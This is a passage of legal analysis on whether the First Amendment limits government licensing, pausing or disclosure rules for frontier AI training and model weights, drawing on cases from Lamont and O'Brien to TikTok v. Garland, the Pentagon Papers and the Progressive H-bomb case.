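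Barthold relies heavily on the reader's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont objected to having to request his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it limited the addressee's rights, without deciding whether the Chinese publisher had any. Barthold argues that if Americans may receive propaganda from a hostile government, they may receive answers from a chatbot.

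Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a model's answers are nobody's speech. The program has no rights, and the developer has built it to produce almost anything, including statements that nobody at the company believes or understands. The Lawfare article gives the example of ChatGPT describing the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. The user did not write the answer either, and may disagree with it.

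Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model's output is not speech because the model has no intention to communicate, and that readers therefore have little or nothing to claim a right to receive. They cite *Miles v. City Council* (1983), in which the owners of a talking cat objected to paying for a business license in Augusta, Georgia. The Eleventh Circuit declined to consider whether the city had violated the cat's freedom of speech.

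That case supports their point about speakers but not the one about readers. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to contest an eviction benefits as much as she would from a pamphlet, and in *Lamont* the reader's interest was enough. But people wrote the *Peking Review*, so *Lamont* does not show that the reader's right extends to text with no human author. Barthold also admits that the Court has not always ruled for the reader. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), it acknowledged that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but let the government deny him a visa.

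In the Lawfare article, Salib and his co-authors propose a middle ground that still limits what the government can do. They treat general-purpose models as tools, which people use to write, translate and revise what they want to say, but also for work with no message, such as designing proteins. The First Amendment protects tools for expression because a government could silence people by taking the tools away, but it protects them less than speech itself. On this view, a law forbidding chatbots to criticize the government would be unconstitutional, while a safety rule that incidentally blocked some answers would usually face intermediate scrutiny or something similar. The article compares such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

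This middle ground is more persuasive than either extreme because it can distinguish censorship of political answers from a rule about weapons. It is less helpful for rules between the two, such as a ban on medical advice from chatbots. That ban might aim at safety, but an official would have to read the answers to enforce it, and Barthold would call it a restriction on content.

The timing of a pause may matter as much as the theory. Millions of people were already using Fable when it went offline, and they could point to answers they had lost. If the government stopped Acme's training run in its second month, nobody would yet have used the model, and older ones would still be available. Barthold's best reply would be *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know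 what was in it. The Court reasoned that cautious booksellers would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Acme's users could argue that stopping the training run would likewise deny them answers they had never had the chance to read.

### The Garcia case

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, became one of the first judges to consider whether a chatbot's words are speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after conversations with the chatbot, and she sued the company that ran it. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

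Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should qualify as speech, and she drew on Barrett's question in *Moody* about human choice. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

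Barthold complains that Conway treated a question Barrett had raised as if Barrett had answered it. That is somewhat unfair, because Conway left the company free to make its case later with evidence. The parties settled before it did so. *Garcia* therefore does not establish that a chatbot's output falls outside the First Amendment, and no other judge has to follow it.

Barthold also thinks that if being a product were enough to lose protection as speech, books would lose it too. *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports him. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the information in a guide to wild mushrooms as a defective product after two people relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which are technical tools. A chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms resembles the book, but one that a company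 sells to run other software may be closer to the chart.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The next important ruling may come from the Eighth Circuit. In May 2026 Minnesota banned companies from letting people use their tools to alter a photo of an identifiable person so that it realistically shows intimate parts the original did not. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits pictures, sued just before the law took effect on August 1.

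In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly argues that xAI provides a tool and says nothing itself. The office quotes xAI's complaint, which describes "images and videos that users create". It adds that xAI cannot sue on behalf of those users, because the company forbids them to make the images at issue and so has different interests. xAI relied on the ink-tax case, among others, and the state replied that the newspaper in that case was itself speaking.

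In Colorado, xAI called building a model an expressive act of its own. In Minnesota, it described the pictures its model produced as its users' creations. That may help xAI avoid blame for the pictures, but it weakens any claim to be the speaker, and developers in general face the same problem. The state's brief overstates the Third Circuit's gun-file decision by citing it as though the judges had found the files not expressive. They held only that the company's complaint had not shown that the files were expressive.

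On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasons: xAI's delay in suing suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm, and the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit issued a one-sentence order stopping enforcement during xAI's appeal and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

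Appeals courts normally grant such orders only when the appeal has a reasonable chance of success, so the judges probably saw some merit in it. But they may be concerned about something other than whether an AI image is speech, such as the law covering too many harmless pictures or punishing companies too readily. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, notes that the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a prohibited use, and expects the appeal to help settle what a company must have known before a state can penalize it. The judges could decide that question by comparing xAI to the bookseller in *Smith*. That would give an AI company some First Amendment protection as a distributor and leave open whether the images are its own speech.

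The appeal concerns finished images, so it will probably not settle whether training is speech. It is more relevant to sharing weights, because the Minnesota law applies to a company that lets someone "access, download, or use" a prohibited tool. A developer that published the weights of an image model able to make these images could fall under the ban.

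## Which First Amendment test would apply to limits on training

Even if a court accepts that training a frontier model is partly speech, the government may be able to require a license for it. Acme's chances would depend on which test the court applied, and that depends largely on what triggers the requirement. A requirement triggered by the amount of computation would probably face intermediate scrutiny, while one triggered by what a model can explain could well face strict scrutiny.

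### Laws aimed at conduct

David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court said that conduct does not count as speech just because someone intends to express an idea by it, but it assumed that the burning was expressive enough for the First Amendment to apply. It then set four conditions for a law that limits speech only incidentally. The government must have the power to make the law, and the law must further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the limit on speech must be no greater than is essential to further it.

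The government met these conditions because draft cards had practical uses. A card proved that a man had registered, listed his local board's address and reminded him to report changes in his circumstances. The law also banned destroying a card in private, so it did not single out protesters.

The last condition is less strict than the word "essential" suggests. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician, to limit noise. The Court upheld the rule without asking whether it was the least restrictive option. It was enough that the city would have controlled noise less effectively without the rule, and that the rule did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

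Some laws do not have to meet even this test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), a New York county had sued under a public health law to close an adult bookstore for a year, after an undercover deputy sheriff saw customers engaging in sexual acts and soliciting prostitution there with the management's knowledge. New York's highest court applied the *O'Brien* test and found the closure too broad. The Supreme Court reversed, because the sexual activity expressed nothing and selling books in the same building did not change that. It said that courts apply First Amendment scrutiny when the penalized conduct is expressive or when a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Justice O'Connor pointed out in a concurrence that otherwise the police could not arrest a newscaster for a traffic violation without a First Amendment analysis.

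If Ohio closed an AI developer's data center for fire code violations, the developer would have no speech claim under *Arcara*, even if the closure ruined a training run. A licensing requirement for training is different because the training itself triggers it. If a judge thinks training has no expressive element, the government can still rely on *Arcara*. Otherwise, the requirement has to satisfy *O'Brien*. The bookstore in *Arcara* could also have reopened at another address, while a nationwide pause would leave the developer nowhere in the country to train.

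Acme's best argument for avoiding *Arcara* rests on *Minneapolis Star*, because the Minnesota tax in that case fell on ink and paper, which express nothing by themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to the tax's special treatment of the press and to its exemption for the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year. Because of the exemption, only 11 publishers, with 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, owed any tax in 1974. Minnesota's only real reason for the tax was revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally.

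Congress would have a better reason for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models, and the Court has accepted that a special characteristic of some companies can justify treating them differently. The threshold would also apply regardless of what a model produces, so a laboratory that trained a protein model above it would need the same license as Acme. A statute that covered only "large language models" would be somewhat harder to defend, because Acme could argue that Congress had singled out machines that produce words.

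### TikTok and age checks

The recent Supreme Court decision most useful to the government is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress made it illegal for American companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of the app's American operations within 270 days. The justices unanimously upheld the law a week after hearing argument. The Court was reluctant to say that a law about who controls a company regulates expression, so it assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sotomayor would have held that it did.

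In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. The provisions aimed at TikTok did not refer to what anyone said on the app, and the government's reason for them, keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to content. The justices also noted that TikTok could not avoid the law by changing its speech. A developer could not avoid a computation threshold that way either, since it would need a license regardless of what it trained its model to do.

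The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. That reason comes much closer to regulating content, and the Court avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. An AI statute could raise the same problem. If Congress passed a license requirement to prevent bioweapons attacks, but several members also gave speeches objecting to chatbots' political views, the government would have to show that Congress would have passed the requirement to prevent the attacks alone.

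TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting it. The Court replied that judges must give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and did not require proof that China had already taken anything. Both points would help a government worried about an AI disaster that has not happened. But the Court stressed that its decision was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration. No foreign adversary controls Acme, so the government could use the Court's reasoning but could not count on the same result.

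Five months later, the Court used intermediate scrutiny again in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices upheld the requirement. They reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court had used a more demanding test in 2004 against a federal law on online sexual material. Justice Kagan would have used strict scrutiny in *Paxton* too, because the Texas law burdened adults' access to speech on the basis of its content (Howe, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, 2025).

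The government might compare a license to an age check, arguing that officials only want to find out whether a model gives answers that Congress may forbid anyway. The comparison depends on whether Congress may forbid them. Children have no right to see the material that Texas was keeping from them, but instructions for growing a pathogen are not on the Court's short list of unprotected speech, which includes obscenity, fraud, incitement and speech integral to crime. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare that the most dangerous capabilities would "almost certainly" count as speech integral to crime or as help for foreign terrorists. That seems too confident, because an answer might qualify when given to a man who has announced a planned attack but would not when given to a vaccine researcher.

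### A security law that depended on content

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled for the government but rejected the First Amendment test it had asked for. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give a foreign terrorist organization "material support", including training and expert advice. Several Americans wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government argued that the *O'Brien* test applied because the statute regulated conduct. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, because the plaintiffs wanted to communicate a message, and whether doing so was a crime depended on what they taught.

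In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court described its test only as "more demanding". Justia's page on the case and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article both call it strict scrutiny. The Court ruled six to three that the government had met the test. The majority deferred to Congress and the executive branch on whether peaceful help ends up serving terrorism, though not on what the First Amendment means. The majority also thought it important that Americans could still speak in the PKK's favor on their own.

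The decision gives the government some hope of defending a content-based AI law, but the decision is unusual. In *Paxton*, the Court said that strict scrutiny serves its purpose only if laws almost never survive it.

### One license, three triggers

Here are three versions of a license requirement. We assume that a court has found at least some protected speech in Acme's work, and we leave aside the separate safeguards that courts require when people need a permit to speak.

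- Computation: "No person may begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without a license."
- Pathogens: "No person may train or release a model able to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen without a license."
- Public trust: "No person may train or release a model likely to cause harm to public trust without a license."

The computation clause would probably face intermediate scrutiny and survive. Paradis regards a language model as pure speech and would apply strict scrutiny, as he would to a law on the tone of a piece of music. But music is fully protected, and in *Ward* the Court still applied intermediate scrutiny to New York's control over how it sounded, because the city was not judging what anyone played. Even if Paradis is right about what a model is, a limit on its size is not necessarily content-based.

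Acme would have a stronger argument that the threshold fits the danger poorly. The clause covers a harmless weather model and misses a dangerous model trained with less computation. Missing the dangerous model does little to help Acme's case, since the Court said in the TikTok case that the government need not address a whole problem at once. Covering the weather model is a bigger weakness under a test where unnecessary burdens count against a law. If Congress fixed this by exempting models by subject, Acme could argue that the law had become content-based. A safer fix would be to grant a quick license to any developer whose earlier models had passed the safety tests.

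The test for the pathogen clause is harder to predict. The Lawfare article argues for intermediate scrutiny because such a rule concerns what a model enables people to do. But an official would have to read the model's answers to know whether the clause applied, and the Court has said a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose. If a model's answers count as speech, *Humanitarian Law Project* is the closer precedent and the more demanding test should apply. The government would have a better claim to intermediate scrutiny if a model designed a virus's genome and sent it straight to laboratory equipment, without explaining anything to a reader.

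The clause as written would probably fail the more demanding test. The government's interest is compelling, but the clause would also cover a model that explained how vaccine makers grow influenza virus in eggs. A narrower clause would have a fair chance if it applied only to models that gave an untrained person substantially more help toward a mass-casualty weapon than published sources do, and let developers get a license by filtering those answers. A filter would leave the rest of the model available, much as the law on terrorist groups left people other ways to speak.

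The public trust clause would almost certainly fail. A model can damage trust by lying about an election or by accurately summarizing a report on police misconduct, so an official would have to decide which messages were harmful. In the TikTok case, Justice Gorsuch objected to the government's concern about hidden manipulation of content: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The clause is also vague. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court found "training" clear enough, unlike words such as "annoying" and "indecent", whose meaning depended on an official's taste.

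### Whether a pause for everyone goes too far

A pause on all training runs above 10²⁶ operations would face the same First Amendment test as the computation clause, but it is harder to justify because it also stops developers whose models have passed every evaluation. If strict scrutiny applied, Acme would probably win. The government would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and Acme could point to a power to stop individual models, security rules for weights, or required delays before companies use new models for research. It could also quote industry leaders, including Amodei, who take the danger seriously but oppose a pause.

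Under intermediate scrutiny, these alternatives would not by themselves defeat the pause. TikTok proposed alternatives including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated for two years. The Court replied that the government has latitude to choose, as long as its choice is not substantially broader than necessary. Congress should still be able to show that it considered the alternatives. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously considered narrower measures that had worked elsewhere.

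The government's best argument for pausing every developer is that the danger extends beyond any one faulty model. If companies are close to automating AI research, an order against one company would let its rivals take the lead, and a regulator cannot test a model before it exists. That argument would be much stronger for a short pause, while an agency prepared tests, than for an open-ended one. ByteDance could end the TikTok ban by selling the app, so a pause that lifted for each developer once it met stated safety conditions would resemble that law more closely than a pause no developer could shorten.

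### The evidence a court would want

The Court has said that a content-neutral law must rest on reasonable findings backed by evidence that is "substantial for a legislative determination". This standard doesn't require scientific proof, but alarming quotations alone would not meet it. For a pathogen risk, the most persuasive evidence would be a controlled trial in which untrained people attempted parts of a laboratory task, some with the model and some with only the internet. Without such a comparison, a developer could reply, as Anthropic did about Fable, that other tools could already do the same thing.

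The government would also need evidence for the restriction it chose. To defend the threshold, it could show how dangerous capabilities differed between smaller and larger training runs. To defend a pause, it would need reason to think that testing and security rules would not be enough, such as records of failed safeguards or stolen weights. If strict scrutiny applied, a court would examine this evidence much more skeptically, as the Supreme Court did with California's studies of violent video games. *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (Calvert, 2026) describes that decision as a strong barrier to weakening free-speech protection for new technologies.

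Much of the best evidence may be secret, because a public account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could be dangerous. The government filed classified evidence in the TikTok case, but the Court relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. Officials could publish a test's design and overall results without the biological details.

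Disagreement within the government about the danger would weaken its case. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court gave weight to the executive branch's agreement with Congress about the danger. If Congress passed a pause over the veto of a president who had called the danger a hoax, a developer challenging the pause would cite his statements.

### Making disclosure a condition of the license

To get a license, Acme would have to tell the government about its training runs, security and test results. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and xAI is relying on that limit to challenge California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, that law has required developers who offer generative AI in the state to post high-level summaries of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or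 personal material.

xAI sued days before the law took effect. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that publishing the information would destroy the value of its trade secrets and so take its property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out a weakness in that claim, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without apparent difficulty.

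The speech claim depends on which of three tests applies. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say. They are more lenient toward laws regulating commercial speech, such as advertising. *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The test from *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisement that did not mention costs clients might have to pay, is the easiest for the government to meet. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

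In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles declined to block the law while the case continued. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain his reasoning in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He hesitated to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising, so he chose *Central Hudson* instead. xAI said the law was really meant to eliminate bias in training data, but Bernal found nothing about bias in the statute.

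Bernal ruled for California, but cautiously. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail, but not yet a likelihood, because he could not tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He also thought the law was probably not too vague. xAI fell short partly because of its evidence, which he criticized as "generalizations and hypotheticals," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

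xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its May brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", a phrase from MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports the state on the speech claim, although the institute exists to defend free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

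Acme would normally send a license application to an agency in confidence, unlike the disclosures AB 2013 requires. That should reduce the trade-secret problem, but it also removes Bernal's reason for using a lenient test, since a confidential filing does not help customers compare anything. The government would probably argue that the application is ordinary regulatory paperwork, like the trial data a drug company files with the FDA. That argument is strong for facts, such as the number of operations or a test score, but weaker for opinions. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online companies to assess the risk of children seeing harmful content on their services, even though the companies would have given the assessments only to the state. It applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to give an opinion on what was harmful.

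Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. An application under the computation clause could consist almost entirely of numbers, while one under the public trust clause would require an essay on a political controversy. The agency could also ask for access to the model and run the most important tests itself, so Acme would not have to write anything about the results.

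## Prior restraint: when the government must approve before anyone may speak

Even a license requirement that would pass intermediate or strict scrutiny poses another problem because it makes the developer wait for approval. If training a model or publishing its weights is speech, the requirement is a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech, or a requirement to get permission, that applies before the speech happens. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech.

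### Why waiting for permission is worse than punishment

In the fall of 1927 a Minneapolis weekly, the *Saturday Press*, claimed that a gangster ran the city's gambling and bootlegging and that the police chief took part in the graft. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. After nine issues the county attorney sued, and a judge permanently barred the owner, Jay Near, from publishing any such periodical. Near's only defense under the law was to prove that his charges were true and that he had published them with good motives.

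The Supreme Court reversed the order in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by a vote of 5–4, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of guaranteeing a free press was to prevent restraints before publication, like those that English licensers had once imposed. Officials whom the paper had falsely accused could still sue for libel, but only after publication. The order would have required Near to satisfy a judge before he could safely publish again.

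There are also practical reasons to distinguish prior restraint from punishment after publication. A prosecutor who wants to punish a publisher has to prove a crime, usually to a jury, while a censor can keep a work from the public just by not answering a request for approval. Someone who disobeys a court's injunction also usually can't argue in his defense that the injunction was unconstitutional, though he could make that argument if he were charged with breaking an ordinary law.

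The government has a good argument for restraining the publication of model weights in advance. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a fine or a prison sentence would come too late to prevent the harm. In Near v. Minnesota, Chief Justice Hughes accepted that the government may block some speech before publication, such as the sailing dates of troopships and the location of troops in wartime.

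### The Pentagon Papers

The Supreme Court considered that exception again in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The *Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam, and the Nixon administration asked courts to stop them from publishing it. The Court ruled for the newspapers six to three. In an unsigned opinion, it held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. The rest of the reasoning is in six concurring opinions (Teaching American History, *New York Times Co. v. United States*).

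Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, set the standard that lawyers now usually cite. He believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Only those two justices signed these words, which Mark and Scher wrongly attribute to the Court's unsigned opinion. Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed the government even less power to block publication. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He complained that the government had argued only that publication "could" or "might" do harm.

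White stressed that Congress had not authorized injunctions against publication. He also warned that the newspapers might still face criminal charges, because a prosecution would not have to meet the standard for an injunction.

Suppose Acme announces that it will post a new model's weights on Monday, and the government asks a judge to stop it. The government's evidence is a controlled trial in which the model helped untrained people with part of the work of making a pathogen. If the weights are speech, that evidence might satisfy intermediate scrutiny but probably not Stewart's standard. The damage would be irreparable, but it would depend on someone downloading the model, deciding to attack and completing the rest of the work, so it would be hard to call direct, immediate or sure. A statute authorizing such injunctions would answer White's objection and give the government a better chance.

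### The hydrogen bomb article

In one case, a judge found that the government had met the standard. In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the editor wanted to show that official secrecy did not protect the public. On February 27 the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

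Judge Robert Warren blocked publication the next day with a temporary order. On March 26 he proposed that a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, try to settle the dispute. When the parties did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

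The experts disagreed about how secret the information was. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, swore that scientists outside the government's weapons programs did not know the design concepts in the article. In a statement reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists wrote that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work it out from public sources. Warren concluded that some of the concepts were not public. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

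Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage a free press, but that this error could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". He also distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which no statute had allowed the government to suppress.

This reasoning would help a government lawyer in an AI case because it lets a judge give extra weight to an irreversible disaster. Warren mentioned a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that another technology, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict. But his findings do not fit Stewart's standard well. He found that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed to build a bomb, and Brennan had rejected that kind of "could" as grounds for a restraint. If a large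 enough possible disaster justifies a restraint at almost any probability, the government could win nearly every case in which it feared such a disaster.

No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and his ruling binds no other judge. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that the government gave up its suit in September, a day after another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published the article that November, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The way the case ended shows that an injunction against one publisher does little once someone else has the same information. An order against Acme would have the same weakness if a thief or a rival laboratory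 posted weights like Acme's.

### Secret data and secret inventions

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the statute behind Warren's injunction, is the usual model for proposals to classify AI research. Most classified information is secret because an official decided it should be. Under the Act, however, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or on the production of nuclear fuel, is "restricted data" until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the rule covers even an idea that a private citizen works out alone. It is a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government may ask a court for an injunction.

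Prosecutors rarely use the rule because, as Mark and Scher explain, a trial can force the government to reveal more secrets. They cite the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. The documents included restricted data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the rule.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only when someone applies for a patent. If a defense agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year and is renewable. An inventor who obeys it may claim compensation for the loss, but one who violates it can forfeit that claim and go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the government imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist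 at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within weeks, after the university protested.

This act would do little to control AI research. A developer that wants to keep a training method from its competitors can choose not to apply for a patent, and a professor can post a paper online without applying for one.

### Classifying research on training methods

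Suppose Congress enacted this rule: "All data on methods that reduce the computation needed to train a frontier model is restricted. No person may publish such data without the approval of the Secretary of Energy." If a professor then found a method that halves that computation, her paper would be restricted as soon as she wrote it.

The professor would have a much stronger First Amendment claim for her paper than Acme would for its weights, because the paper explains an idea to other researchers in English and mathematics. If the government asked for an injunction, a court would apply the Pentagon Papers standard. Mark and Scher expect the government to need hard evidence of danger, and they consider this the largest obstacle to classifying AI research. They also point out that labeling research as classified does not restrain anyone until the government enforces the label. But the rule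 here forbids publication without approval, so the professor could challenge it as a permit requirement even if nobody had sued her.

The government would cite *Progressive* and argue that her method, like Morland's article, would let a hostile country catch up sooner. The comparison is flawed because a hydrogen bomb design has one main use, while a cheaper training method helps people build translation tools and medical models as well as dangerous systems. The harm is also less direct, because someone would have to read the paper, obtain thousands of chips, train a dangerous model and misuse it. Researchers abroad might also publish the same method a month later. The rule would probably be unconstitutional, at least as applied to people working without government money or secrets.

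A narrower rule would have a better chance in court. Congress could restrict only a specific technique, such as one that reliably gets a model to design more dangerous viruses, and require the government to show that nobody had already published it. The government could also classify research that it funds or conducts. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book about Vietnam because he had published it without the review he had agreed to. Researchers who agreed to similar terms in return for access to a secret federal project would have much weaker claims than the professor.

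Scientists can also keep secrets by choice, as some physicists did before the United States entered the Second World War. Mark and Scher describe how American researchers withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they could not get enough of. The First Amendment would not stop AI companies from making a similar agreement, though antitrust law might.

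### The safeguards a permit system needs

Most proposals for AI licenses would require a developer to apply and wait for an answer, rather than ban a particular piece of information. Courts sometimes allow permit systems for speech, but the procedure they require depends on what the official is judging.

Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore movie theater, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's Board of Censors. The state convicted him even though it admitted that the film would have received a license. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Justice Brennan wrote that a censor's job is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a court would. Maryland's highest court, for example, had overturned the board in every reported case, and one of those films waited six months for a final decision.

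The U.S. Supreme Court let states require theaters to submit films for approval, but only with three safeguards. First, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Second, the censor must quickly either grant the license or go to court, and may block the film in the meantime only for a short, fixed period. Third, the courts must reach a final decision promptly. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court held that Chicago's film ordinance gave the city too long, 50 to 57 days, before it had to go to court.

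These safeguards would not make every refusal lawful. Brennan explained in a footnote to his Pentagon Papers opinion that *Freedman* concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The censor's task was to separate unprotected films from protected ones. If a model's answers are protected speech, the government would need a strong enough reason to suppress them, however good its procedures. Mark and Scher's confidence that safeguards would save an approval system is therefore better justified for a license that depends on security or the amount of computation than for one that depends on what a model can explain.

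The Court dealt with officials' discretion in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988). A Cleveland newspaper wanted to put coin-operated newspaper boxes on the sidewalks of Lakewood, Ohio, where an ordinance let the mayor refuse permits and attach any terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". The newspaper sued without applying for a permit, and the Court struck down the mayor's discretion by four votes to three. A paper that needed the mayor's approval every year might soften its criticism of him, and nobody could prove that it had. An AI developer that needed a license for each new model would be in much the same position.

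In *Lakewood*, the Court limited this kind of challenge to permits with a close connection to expression. It said building permits would seldom work as censorship, even when a newspaper needs one for its offices. A license to build a data center resembles a building permit, a license to publish weights is closer to a permit for newspaper boxes, and a license for training falls somewhere between them.

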